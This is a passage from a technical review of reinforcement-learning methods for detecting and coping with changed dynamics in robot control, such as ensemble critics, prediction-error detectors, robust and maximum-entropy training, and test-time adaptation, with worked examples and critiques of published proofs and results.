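The proof doesn't establish this. Let D be the largest difference that the new parameter makes to a one-step calculation of the return (the reward plus the discounted value of the next state). The gap in returns, multiplied by (1 + γ), is at least D. But the assumptions limit how much things can change, so they give only an upper limit on D. The proof substitutes this limit for D, even though D could be smaller or even zero, in which case the gap could also be zero.

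A counterexample is a cart on a level, frictionless track, with a reward equal to minus its distance from a target. Gravity has no effect on the cart's horizontal motion, so changing it doesn't change the returns. The assumptions hold, with L_R = 1 and L_T = 0, but for γ = 0.99 the claimed inequality implies that raising gravity by 5 must change some return by at least 2.5. The assumptions do support an upper bound, which Danesh and colleagues also derive, on how much a small shift can change the returns.

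Even a correct lower bound would concern the true returns rather than the variance of trained critics. Danesh and colleagues give an identity that shows the difference. If μ is the critics' average prediction, σ² their variance and Qₜ the correct return in the new environment, then

average squared error = σ² + (μ − Qₜ)²

High variance guarantees a large error, but the error can also be large when the variance is low. In the example of the five models, the same identity gives 0.0002 + 2.25, where the variance is only 0.0002. According to the paper's appendix, critics can agree by coincidence in regions where they had no training, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in the main text.

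UARL may still work in practice, because it trains the critics to react to particular changes. Each critic learns to match its usual training target on ordinary data, while an extra loss term pushes it away from that target on data from a simulator with altered physics. The critics can then disagree on state–action pairs that are typical of the altered physics. However, the two objectives conflict on pairs that occur under both the ordinary and the altered physics. The extra term also does not push the critics away from one another, so it does not prevent them from all moving in the same direction.

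Danesh and colleagues tested their method, UARL, on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, by increasing its body mass to five and then ten times the original. UARL separated familiar from unfamiliar masses more consistently than the methods they compared it with. As they widened the range of masses in training, critic variance on data from the target environment fell and return in that environment rose. But the comparison covers only three training stages, and both quantities could improve with training even if critic variance does not reliably predict return.

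They also used UARL to decide when a policy was ready for ANYmal, a real four-legged robot. They recorded ten runs of a safe policy on the robot and computed the critics' variance on those recordings. The variance exceeded the threshold for a policy trained with the body mass varied by up to 1 kg either way, so they rejected that policy. After further training with a range of 3 kg, the variance was low enough, and the robot completed 60-second walks on three surfaces without failing, including with a 3 kg load. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the rejected policy would have failed.

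### Comparing predictions with outcomes

*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) builds monitors that forecast the next observation and measure how far the forecast is from the actual one. The main version uses five recurrent networks, each of which produces eight possible next observations. The anomaly score is the average distance between these 40 samples and the actual observation.

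They tested it in seven simulated environments with trained, frozen policies. At a random moment in each run, they introduced one of four sensor faults or one of four changes to the dynamics, including wind, altered gravity, and different masses or motor power. They kept the changes mild enough that the policy didn't fail at once, since a crash is easy to detect. On cart-pole, for example, gravity varied between 9 and 11, and the average return fell from 500 to 405.

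The table shows the main monitor's results in four of the environments. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal time steps that triggered an alarm.

| Environment | AUROC, sensor faults | AUROC, changed dynamics | Delay, changed dynamics | False alarms, changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.98 | 0.84 | 3.6 steps | 16% |
| LunarLander | 1.00 | 0.82 | 6.7 steps | 8% |
| Ant | 1.00 | 0.78 | 2.6 steps | 7% |
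| Walker2D | 0.74 | 0.87 | 4.4 steps | 11% |

Danesh and Fern conclude that changed dynamics are harder to detect than sensor faults. This is true for this monitor in six of the seven environments, all except Walker2D, a two-legged walker.

The short delays look less impressive next to the false-alarm rates. An alarm that went off at random on 16% of steps would take about six steps to go off after a change, on average, so the cart-pole monitor's 3.6 steps is only a modest improvement on chance. At Ant's rate of 7%, random alarms would take about 14 steps, so 2.6 is much better. Danesh and Fern consider the false-alarm rates far too high for practical use and say they need to fall by orders of magnitude.

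PEDM, which Haider et al. introduced in 2023, also uses the action. An ensemble of probabilistic networks predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the score is the squared distance between the observed next state and the closest of many sampled predictions:

z = min over all samples ‖s′ − ŝ′‖²

Using the closest sample keeps the score low when the environment is random and several next states are plausible. If the samples are the five predictions for the cart with the new motor, the closest is 1.02 and the score is 1.48², or about 2.2. With the old motor, the score would be close to zero.

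*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink et al., 2024) reports that PEDM beat Danesh and Fern's monitor in almost all of Haider et al.'s tests with changed dynamics and tied with it on Danesh and Fern's benchmark.

A later benchmark compares prediction error with ensemble disagreement more directly. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight detectors on one trained LunarLander policy, with nine kinds of fault and 20 episodes of each. PEDM had an average AUROC of 0.874, against 0.720 for disagreement among models that predict the next state. Only PEDM's score uses the next state that actually occurred. The averages include sensor faults, so they don't isolate changes in dynamics, but PEDM was also the best of the eight detectors on each of the three faults that rescaled the lander's motion:

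| Change to the lander's motion | PEDM's AUROC |
|---|---|
| Constant rescaling | 0.927 |
| Rescaling that grows over 200 steps | 0.869 |
| Rescaling only when the main engine fires | 0.636 |

The low score in the last row may be partly due to the benchmark's labelling. Every step after the fault begins is labelled abnormal, even when the main engine is off and the physics are normal. If the engine fired on 30% of steps, a detector that was perfect on those steps and no better than chance on the rest would score only 0.65.

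When an engine control was stuck, the best detector (0.919) instead scored how rare the data would have been in normal flight. A stuck control can carry the lander into unfamiliar states, so this result is compatible with the argument about frozen ensembles.

### Small changes over many steps

One-step-ahead prediction can miss a disturbance that is small at each step but persistent. Nasvytis and colleagues designed DEXTER for such cases. It computes statistics such as peaks, medians and correlations over time from the last ten observations, then uses isolation forests to score how unusual those statistics are. An isolation forest splits the data at random points and gives a high score to cases that it separates from the rest in few splits.

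To turn these scores into an alarm, they add up the excess over the normal average:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

where Aₜ is the current score and Ā the average in normal operation. The alarm goes off when S passes a threshold, which they set so that about 1% of normal episodes would trigger it. If the normal average is 1 and the threshold is 2, a steady score of 1.2 triggers the alarm after about ten steps and a score of 4 triggers it immediately.

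In their new tests, the environment contained noise from the start, and the change was that successive noise values became correlated. For noise added to cart-pole's observations, DEXTER's AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.93, while PEDM's was between 0.51 and 0.62. The order reversed for large physical changes. These are the results when Nasvytis and colleagues altered the masses in cart-pole, with PEDM using the same method of adding up scores for its alarm:

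| Change in mass | PEDM AUROC | DEXTER AUROC | PEDM detection time | DEXTER detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.60 | 0.75 | 151 steps | 46 steps |
| Severe | 0.90 | 0.66 | 3 steps | 51 steps |

Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two. However, DEXTER's AUROC was suspiciously uniform, between 0.71 and 0.76 across five kinds of minor change in each of two environments. A detector that responded to the change itself would probably detect some kinds better than others. One possible explanation is that DEXTER's score tends to rise during an episode whether or not anything has changed. The changes always come partway through, so a rising score would separate the steps before the change from those after it.

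Other detectors have this problem too. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten policies in each. When they labelled the later part of normal episodes as abnormal, eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to detect a change, although none had occurred. They correct for this by comparing each step after a real change with the same step of a normal episode that has the same random seed. In the earlier benchmark, this comparison lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54.

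The new detector in this study, ACTI, scores how likely a transition is under a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current one, and a backward model, which predicts the current state from the next. It had the highest AUROC, 0.958, and took 1.7 microseconds per transition, compared with 222 for PEDM. But a version with only the forward model did about as well and raised alarms sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend that version.

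Much of the benefit came from ordinary processing of the scores. Averaging them over the last 20 steps instead of using one at a time raised the AUROC by 0.040, and adjusting for the normal level at each time step added 0.009. Including the action in the models added only 0.010, although it shortened the delay by six steps. The small gain in AUROC is less surprising if the policy is frozen and its action distribution is sharp, because the state then almost determines the action.

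### Combining unfamiliar observations with action entropy

For robot policies that take camera images, accurately predicting the next image is difficult. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines two other signals in a system called FIPER, which raises an alarm only if both the recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy's sampled actions are widely spread.

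Unfamiliarity is measured with two networks. A fixed one with random weights takes the policy's internal image features as input, and the other learns to copy its outputs on data from successful trials. The copy is accurate for familiar features and tends to be poor for new ones, so the size of the mismatch is the score. Spread is measured by sampling many short action sequences for the same observation, sorting the predicted hand positions into bins and computing the entropy at each future step. Entropy suits this purpose better than variance because a robot may have two good options. If half the samples cluster tightly on the left and half on the right, the variance is high, but the entropy is only about ln 2.

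Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks, including stacking blocks, and two real-world tasks, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. They changed the sizes and positions of objects or the rope's initial arrangement, so most changes were to the starting state. FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 0.78, which is the average of the share of failures it flagged and the share of successes it did not flag. Entropy alone scored 0.74, unfamiliarity alone 0.67 and the best earlier method 0.69. Action entropy can therefore help predict failure in robots that learned by imitation, at least when the change is visible in the image.

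The results depend heavily on how the alarm combines the scores and which thresholds it uses. The table gives detection time as a fraction of the maximum episode length.

| Alarm condition | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful trials stopped | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Varies with time | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Both scores high | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
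| Either score high | Conformal constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Either score high | Varies with time | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |

The main result uses a time-varying threshold, which the usual conformal guarantee doesn't cover. That guarantee limits only false alarms under the original conditions. Römer and colleagues also chose the threshold type and the length of the averaging window by performance on these same five tasks. They did this for every method, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but accuracy on a new task could be lower.

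FIPER doesn't compare predicted outcomes with real ones. If a robot's motor weakened while the images still looked familiar, nothing would directly cause either of FIPER's signals to rise.

### The value of an alarm

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common changes are. Suppose a detector goes off in 90% of episodes with a change and 10% of those without. If one episode in ten has a change, half of the alarms are correct. If one in a hundred does, only about 8% are correct.

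Whether to act on an alarm also depends on the fallback. Suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time in normal conditions and 20% after a change, while a slower fallback controller succeeds 70% of the time in both. Switching raises the success rate by 50 percentage points if the alarm is correct and lowers it by 25 if the alarm is false, so it improves the average only if more than a third of alarms are correct. With this detector, that condition is met if one episode in ten has a change, but not if only one in a hundred does.

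Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms, but the system keeps moving while the monitor waits. Suppose a monitor averages its score over 20 steps, the normal score is 0.8 and the alarm threshold is 1.5. A change that raises the score to 10 triggers the alarm in two steps, while one that raises it to 2 takes twelve. With the stronger motor, the cart's distance from its target grows by a quarter at each step, so after twelve steps it is more than 14 times its starting value. The best delay therefore depends on how quickly the system becomes unrecoverable, which AUROC doesn't measure.

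The fallback also has to work under the new conditions. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that parks at the side of the road, but a cart-pole controller that stops pushing will drop the pole. Planning worked well at high gravity in Li's experiments, where the models kept learning, but a planner with a frozen model can do worse than the policy it replaces. If the planner still assumes a motor strength of 1, it will choose the action −x to reach the target in one step. With a true strength of 2.5, the cart ends up 1.5 times as far away on the other side, compared with 1.25 times under the original policy. Switching to this planner would make the outcome worse even if the alarm were correct and immediate, unless the controller also used the observed motion to correct its estimate of motor strength.

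## Policies trained or adapted to cope with a shift

Engineers can try to make the policy itself choose well after a shift, instead of handing control to a fallback. They can train it on a wider range of conditions, give it a memory so it can infer which conditions it faces, or keep updating it during use.

A more capable policy can narrow the gap between confidence and success even if its confidence is no better informed. The monitor described earlier, which always reports a 95% chance of success, is off by 55 percentage points when a shift cuts the robot's success rate to 40%. If a more robust policy still succeeded 80% of the time, the monitor would be off by only 15 points, but it couldn't tell which episodes would fail. Better control after a shift is therefore not evidence of better confidence. Research on robust training mostly reports returns, success rates and tracking errors, which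 measure only control.

### Robustness from maximum-entropy training

Maximum-entropy training can leave a policy with several ways of doing a task, so if a change blocks one, another may still work. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, set out to prove that such policies are robust to a definable set of changes in dynamics.

They imagine an opponent who knows the policy and picks the worst dynamics from an allowed set. The set contains all dynamics p̃ whose divergence from the training dynamics p stays, on average, within a budget ε. For discrete states and actions, the divergence over an episode is

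d(p, p̃) = Σₜ ln Σ_a′ Σ_s′ p(s′|sₜ,a′) / p̃(s′|sₜ,a′)

The ratio is large where the new dynamics make a once common transition rare. The opponent can use the budget for large changes in a few states or small changes in many. According to the paper, the budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a more random policy should tolerate larger changes.

To do well on a reward r under all these dynamics, the agent has to train on a different, pessimistic reward:

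r̄ = (1/T)·ln r + H(s′|s,a)

where T is the number of steps and H(s′|s,a) is the entropy of the next state. The logarithm makes low rewards weigh more, so that a drop from 1 to 0.1 costs as much as a drop from 10 to 1. The entropy term favours states where the environment is already random, which an opponent should find harder to exploit. Computing it requires a model of the dynamics, unless the randomness is the same everywhere. The theorem then states that, for every dynamics in the set, the policy's reward plus entropy is at least T·exp(J), where J is the maximum-entropy objective computed with r̄ under the training dynamics.

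The theorem can't be right as stated for discrete actions. A counterexample is an environment with one state and two actions, each of which earns a reward of 1 at each of ten steps. The only possible dynamics keep the agent where it is. Their divergence from themselves is 10 ln 2, or 6.93. With a uniform policy the budget is also 6.93, so these dynamics belong to the set. The pessimistic reward is zero, so J equals the total entropy, 6.93, and the theorem guarantees a value of 10·exp(6.93) = 10,240. The true value is 10 + 6.93, or about 17.

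A weaker bound does hold. The return under new dynamics is at least T·exp(L − D), where L is the average log reward under the old dynamics and D is the total Kullback–Leibler divergence of the old dynamics from the new, also averaged over old episodes. In the example, this gives 10, the correct return. But the bound applies to every policy, including deterministic ones, so it gives no reason to prefer a random policy.

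The case for robustness therefore depends on the experiments, which are encouraging. Eysenbach and Levine trained SAC and TD3, a standard method without an entropy bonus, to push a puck to a goal, then added an obstacle. The TD3 policy always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the SAC policy used many routes and often got past. On a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst hole position within a given distance. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved slightly. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres only SAC still succeeded, and beyond that neither did.

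When the experimenters moved the puck partway through an episode, only the policy trained with the largest weight on entropy coped with the bigger displacements. In tests with altered masses, a large weight made maximum-entropy training at least competitive with two methods designed for robustness.

These policies can succeed without detecting the shift, just by varying their actions. If a policy takes each of two routes half the time and an obstacle blocks one, it succeeds half the time. Unless its observations include the obstacle, its action entropy where the routes split is the same as before.

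### Tasks that need precise control

Varying its actions helps an agent only where many actions work. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that an entropy bonus, which rewards this variety, can draw an agent away from the states where it has to be precise.

In the simplest example, the agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state, the agent picks again, and its reward is 1 if the number is between −0.1 and 0.1 and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, the reward is always −1. The best possible return is therefore 1, which the agent can get only through the good state.

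The entropy bonus reverses this ranking. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has a differential entropy of ln w. The safe interval in the good state is 0.2 wide, so with an entropy weight α of 1 and no discounting, that state is worth about 1 + ln 0.2, or −0.61. In the bad state every action is equally poor, so the agent can use the whole range, which is 2 wide, and the state is worth about −1 + ln 2, or −0.31. Under the Boltzmann form, the actions that lead to the bad state then have a total probability of about 58%. SAC had to use a Gaussian and centred it in the wrong half of the range, while PPO chose the correct half.

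In this example, the bad state looks better only when α is above about 0.87. Choosing α is hard because a value that gives a policy several routes around an obstacle may also keep it from learning a manoeuvre with little margin for error. Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem can be arbitrarily bad, because adding suitable states to an environment can make the maximum-entropy policy follow any distribution at a chosen state while leaving the truly optimal policy unchanged.

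Their experiments suggest that this happens in realistic tasks too. SAC learned to fly a simulated quadrotor along a path under simplified dynamics but always failed under realistic ones, where PPO succeeded. SAC also did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle and controlling a four-legged robot, but better on Hopper, Acrobot and a task that required going around a wall. When Zhang and colleagues left the entropy bonus out of SAC wherever it greatly changed the estimated action values, SAC controlled the vehicle and the quadrotor better.

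SAC never learned the task in these cases, so a shift between training and use did not cause the failures. But they show that the training objective can produce high entropy in a state where only a narrow range of actions is safe.

### Training against bad outcomes

Another approach gives more weight to bad outcomes during training. Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, replace the expected return E[R] with

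(1/β)·ln E[exp(βR)] ≈ E[R] + (β/2)·Var[R]

where a negative β penalises variance. With β = −1, a gamble that returns 8 or 14 with equal probability is worth 8.69, so the agent prefers a certain 10 although the gamble averages 11.

The test used a grid of 25 cells, where an agent collects items and delivers them to a fixed target. Each move gives a reward of −1, each delivery gives 15, and an item disappears after ten steps. The shift changed where new items tended to appear. This alters the probabilities of the next state, so it counts as a change in dynamics, although the agent's own moves work as before.

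The table shows each method's performance under the shift, scaled so that a simple greedy rule scores 0% and ordinary SAC trained on the shifted distribution scores 100%. The three robust methods are shown at their best settings.

| Training method | Gain under shift | Effect on the original distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | 20% | Reference |
| Risk-sensitive SAC | 53% | Better, unless β is too strongly negative |
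| SAC with continued entropy regularisation | 60% | Worse as the entropy weight rises |
| SAC with at least 40% of items placed at random | 60–80% | Better with a little randomness, worse with a lot |

The choice between the two SAC variants depends on how common the original conditions will be. Enders and colleagues calculate that the risk-sensitive version has the better weighted average if those conditions get at least 37% of the weight. Placing items at random worked best under the shift, but it requires a simulator and some idea of what might change.

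The theory averages exponentials over all possible next states before taking the logarithm, but the practical algorithm uses one recorded next state at a time. The logarithm then cancels the exponential, so the algorithm is not averse to randomness in the environment. It is averse only to randomness in the policy's own next action, and this aversion fades as the policy becomes more deterministic. Enders and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is biased but find that it works well. Their results therefore support the algorithm more than they support the theory of risk that motivated it.

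*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) targets changed dynamics more directly. Its method, RAPO, trains a PPO policy as if the environment were less favourable than the simulator. RAPO multiplies the probability of each next state s′ by exp(−ηV(s′)), where V(s′) is the state's estimated value, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A second network predicts η so that the altered dynamics stay within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence of the original ones.

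Suppose two next states are equally likely and have values of 10 and 0. With η = 0.1, the good state's probability falls from 50% to 27%, and the average value from 5 to 2.7. The divergence is 0.11 nats. A larger budget would allow a larger η and more pessimistic training.

RAPO also trains on a set of simulators with different physical parameters. Ordinary domain randomisation samples them evenly, whereas RAPO more often samples those in which the current policy does badly. The weight of simulator k is proportional to ρₖ·exp(−βhₖ), where ρₖ is its original weight and hₖ is the policy's estimated value in that simulator.

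Kim and Sreenath first tested RAPO on a simulated two-legged walker. They scaled its mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time to between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal, and treated 0.8 to 1.2 as the training range. RAPO roughly matched PPO inside that range and lost much less performance outside it. Removing either the pessimistic next states or the reweighted simulators made the policy less robust.

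In a second task, a quadrotor used a flexible cable to carry a load along a path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kilograms and cables of up to 0.5 metres. The shifted test doubled both limits and the range of the random forces. The table gives the average tracking error in centimetres, excluding episodes that ended in a crash. EPOpt trains a policy on its worst episodes, and RARL trains it against an opponent that disturbs the robot.

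| Method | Crashes after shift | Error after shift | Error, training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO's advantage is large, but the crash rates are less precise than they look. Kim and Sreenath say the rates come from 20 episodes, but 20 episodes could not produce a rate of 12% or 16%. If RAPO did fly 20 episodes without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as about 14%.

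A forecaster that always predicted a safe flight would be wrong in 40% of PPO's shifted episodes and in none of RAPO's, entirely because RAPO flew more safely. RAPO's theory gives no reason to expect its action distribution to spread out after a shift, because the robust problem it starts from has at least one deterministic optimal policy.

### Inferring the dynamics from history

That robust problem lets an opponent choose the dynamics separately for each state and action. The past is then no help in predicting the future, and Kim and Sreenath note that a policy with memory can do no better than the best memoryless one. Many real changes, however, persist. A heavier load stays heavy for the whole flight, so what happened a second ago is evidence of what will happen next.

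In the example of the cart with the unknown motor, a controller can use this evidence to reach the target in two steps. If the strength b is either 1 or 2.5, the memoryless compromise of −0.57x reduces the error to about 43% of its previous value at each step, which leaves 1.5% of the original error after five steps. A controller with memory can take the same first action and compare the cart's positions before and after it. From x = 1, the cart moves to 0.43 if b is 1 and to about −0.43 if b is 2.5. The controller can then calculate b and use −x/b as its second action.

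With this evidence among its inputs, the controller chooses a different push for each motor at the same position, so the missing-input argument doesn't apply to it. Its entropy can still be zero throughout, so it doesn't show whether the controller has identified the motor. The controller's estimate of b is more useful, because it can be checked against every further movement.

Memory can also hold old evidence for too long. Suppose the controller averages its estimates of b over the last 20 steps and takes the action −x/b̂, where b̂ is that average. If b changes from 1 to 2.5, the average rises by only 0.075 per step, and the error grows for four steps, to about 2.4 times its starting value, before it shrinks. A shorter memory would react faster but would be more sensitive to noise. If noise shifts each measured position change by about 0.1, a push of size 1 gives b to within about 0.1,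 while a push of 0.01 gives it only to within about 10. A controller close to its target makes only small pushes, so it learns little about its motor.

A neural network has to learn this kind of inference by training in varied environments. RL² and PSBL, the frozen-weight methods described earlier, train on many tasks or many versions of a robot. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, a 2026 study of policy adaptation at test time, also uses feedback on the outcomes of the robot's actions. A network trained on motor strengths between 0.5 and 1.5 may not recognise a strength of 2.5, even though the arithmetic in the cart example works for any strength.

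### Lowering entropy at test time

Other methods change the policy's weights during use, some of them without any reward. The idea comes from image classification. *ETAGE* (2024) describes how a classifier can adapt to new images by lowering the entropy of its own predictions, usually by adjusting only the normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals.

*Test-time Adapted Reinforcement Learning with Action Entropy Regularization* (Xu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) adapts policies at test time after they have been trained on fixed recordings. Its method, TARL, lowers the entropy of the action probabilities in tasks with discrete actions and a similar measure, based on a Gaussian, in tasks with continuous ones. It updates only the layer-normalisation parameters and limits the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy. On a Hopper task from the D4RL benchmark,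 its return was 13.6% higher than that of CQL, a standard offline method.

TARL therefore makes the policy sharper, and its objective contains nothing that checks whether the sharper choice is right. With two actions, let z be the logit gap and p the probability of the first action. The entropy H changes with the gap at the rate

dH/dz = −z·p(1 − p)

z is positive when the first action is more probable and negative when the second is. Lowering the entropy moves z further from zero, so the update makes the more probable action at that observation even more probable. A policy that gives a push a probability of 0.7 moves towards 0.8 or 0.9 whether or not the push still works. The limit on divergence restricts how far the policy moves but doesn't change the direction.

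This may still improve control, because the normalisation parameters affect every observation, so an update that sharpens the policy at one observation can change its preferred action at another. Sharpening can also be sensible for policies trained on recordings. The danger there is taking an action that the recordings never covered, and sharpening makes that less likely. This reasoning does not apply when new dynamics have made a familiar action wrong. A policy that is already at 0.9987 would hardly change in any case, since the slope there is about a twentieth of its value at 0.7. TARL raises the action probability automatically, so if someone reads it as a chance of success, overconfidence grows unless actual success rises just as much.

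TEMPO, the method in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026), raises an entropy instead of lowering one. Its critic predicts a whole distribution of returns for each action, and TEMPO adjusts the policy to increase

Q(o,a) + λ·H(Z(o,a))

where Z is the predicted distribution, Q its mean and H its entropy. The second term discourages updates that chase a high value about which the critic is very certain. This entropy describes the possible returns of one action, so raising it need not make the policy's choice of action any less sharp. The objective uses the original critic and contains no observed next state, so it can't correct a prediction that new dynamics have made wrong at a familiar observation.

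### Exploring again after a change

If the agent still receives rewards, it can keep learning, and a policy that has become too sharp may then learn slowly because it rarely tries anything new. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, raise the entropy bonus when the environment appears to be changing. Their theory balances two costs in each round:

C₁·α/λ + C₂·λ

Here α measures how far the best policy has moved, λ is the strength of the entropy bonus, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is the loss from following the change too slowly, and the second is the loss from acting randomly without need. Their sum is smallest at λ = √(C₁α/C₂), so if α is four times as large, the best λ is twice as large.

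An agent can't observe α, so the method, adaptive entropy scheduling, uses temporal-difference errors instead. Each error is the difference between a predicted return and the reward received plus the prediction for the next state. The signal is the 90th percentile of the sizes of recent errors. Unlike a frozen policy's action distribution, this signal reflects what happened after the action.

Wang and colleagues added the schedule to four algorithms and tested it on 12 tasks with changing goals or physics. The table shows the share of training, averaged over the tasks, that the agents spent recovering their earlier performance after abrupt changes. MEow is a more recent maximum-entropy method.

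| Algorithm | Usual entropy setting | With adaptive scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 14.0% | 7.7% |
| PPO | 12.1% | 8.4% |
| Soft Q-learning | 15.7% | 9.7% |
| MEow | 11.6% | 6.4% |

Recovery was faster with the schedule on every task, but adapting to change may not explain all of the overall benefit. On the simulated robots of the MuJoCo suite, the schedule raised SAC's average performance under abrupt changes from 0.67 to 0.87, on a scale where ordinary SAC scores 1 in a steady environment. It raised the score even in a steady environment, from 1 to 1.24. The theory doesn't fully cover the schedule, because the proof requires a λ that never decreases, while the method is meant to reduce exploration once the environment settles.

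With this method, prediction errors can make a policy's entropy reflect a change in dynamics, much as disagreement between policies raises entropy in LEEP. A single λ applies to the whole policy, so its value doesn't show which actions or states have become unreliable.

Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization*, direct exploration more selectively. Their method, EPPO, has the critic estimate a distribution over a state's value, with variance

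β/(α − 1) + β/(ν(α − 1))

where α, β and ν are outputs of the network. The first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic. With α = 3, β = 2 and ν = 0.5, they are 1 and 2. If ν rises to 100 as evidence accumulates, the epistemic part falls to 0.01 and the aleatoric part stays at 1. EPPO turns this variance into a standard deviation for each estimated advantage and adds a multiple of it as a bonus. The bonus uses both terms, so some of it can remain where outcomes are random for reasons that no amount of exploration would remove.

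The tests used two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. One set of tests changed the floor's friction every 500,000 steps, and the other gradually weakened some of the joints and then restored them.

| Method | Average final return, changing friction | Average final return, weakened joints |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,475 | 2,310 |
| EPPO without the exploration bonus | 2,790 | 2,881 |
| EPPO with the bonus, better of two versions | 3,120 | 3,074 |

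The new critic alone accounted for about three quarters of the gain with weakened joints and about half with changing friction. Akgül and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a state's value rises when the dynamics change, which keeps the critic learning. The critic's only input is the state, so its uncertainty at a familiar state can rise only after it has trained on data from the new dynamics. Akgül and colleagues say they did not investigate whether the uncertainties are calibrated, or how closely calibration is related to performance. EPPO's higher returns are therefore not evidence that its uncertainty estimates are accurate.

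Both methods also need a lot of experience after a change. A robot that can relearn over hundreds of thousands of simulated steps may fall within a second on a real floor, before it has had time to adapt.

### Detecting a change and correcting for it

Storing a correction for each known kind of change would avoid relearning. Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, tried this with a simulated walker whose torso was made three or five times as heavy. A planner with a learned model controlled the walker from camera images.

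A frozen image network summarises the last few frames as a vector, and the system finds the nearest of several stored averages, one for normal conditions and one for each known shift. If normal conditions are nearest, the original controller acts alone. Otherwise a small network trained for that shift adds a correction:

a = a_base + Δa

Zhao calls these networks local experts. Each one trains on pairs of actions from the shifted environment, one from a high-return stretch and one from a low-return stretch, and learns to move the controller's action towards the better one without changing the original controller.

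A simple density model of the image vectors separated normal from shifted conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.99, even for unseen torso masses. The experts raised returns by 5 to 8 points, with similar gains when Zhao reused them on new random seeds. These gains were statistically significant in 30 paired trials, but the original controller earned only about 26 out of a maximum of 1,000 with the heavier torso, and the corrected robot could still hardly walk.

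The alternatives to local experts worsened control under normal conditions. Fine-tuning the whole controller lowered performance by 20 points in one set of trials and 50 in another, and using a single correction for all conditions lowered it by 410. The local experts caused no significant loss because the system usually left them out when conditions were normal.

An expert could also lower the controller's return under the shift it had trained for. With weakened motors, the average return fell from 65 to 48 when the expert was active, although the difference was only marginally significant. Returns without the expert varied widely in this case, so a high return may have reflected luck more than better actions. Zhao finds that the method works best when a shift makes the controller fail in a consistent way.

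The title's contrast is fair for these tests, but the detector may have been responding to the walker's failure more than to the altered physics. A walker that earns 26 points has probably fallen or is close to falling, and its camera images would look abnormal whatever the cause. With lower friction or doubled joint damping, the original controller still earned 935 and 976 points respectively. In both cases the nearest-average rule classified about 99% of the frames as normal, although the dynamics had changed.

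The system could detect a heavier torso but provided little information about its mass. Eight methods for separating known torso masses from new ones had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.67. Reliable detection is therefore not enough for a correction that depends on the mass.
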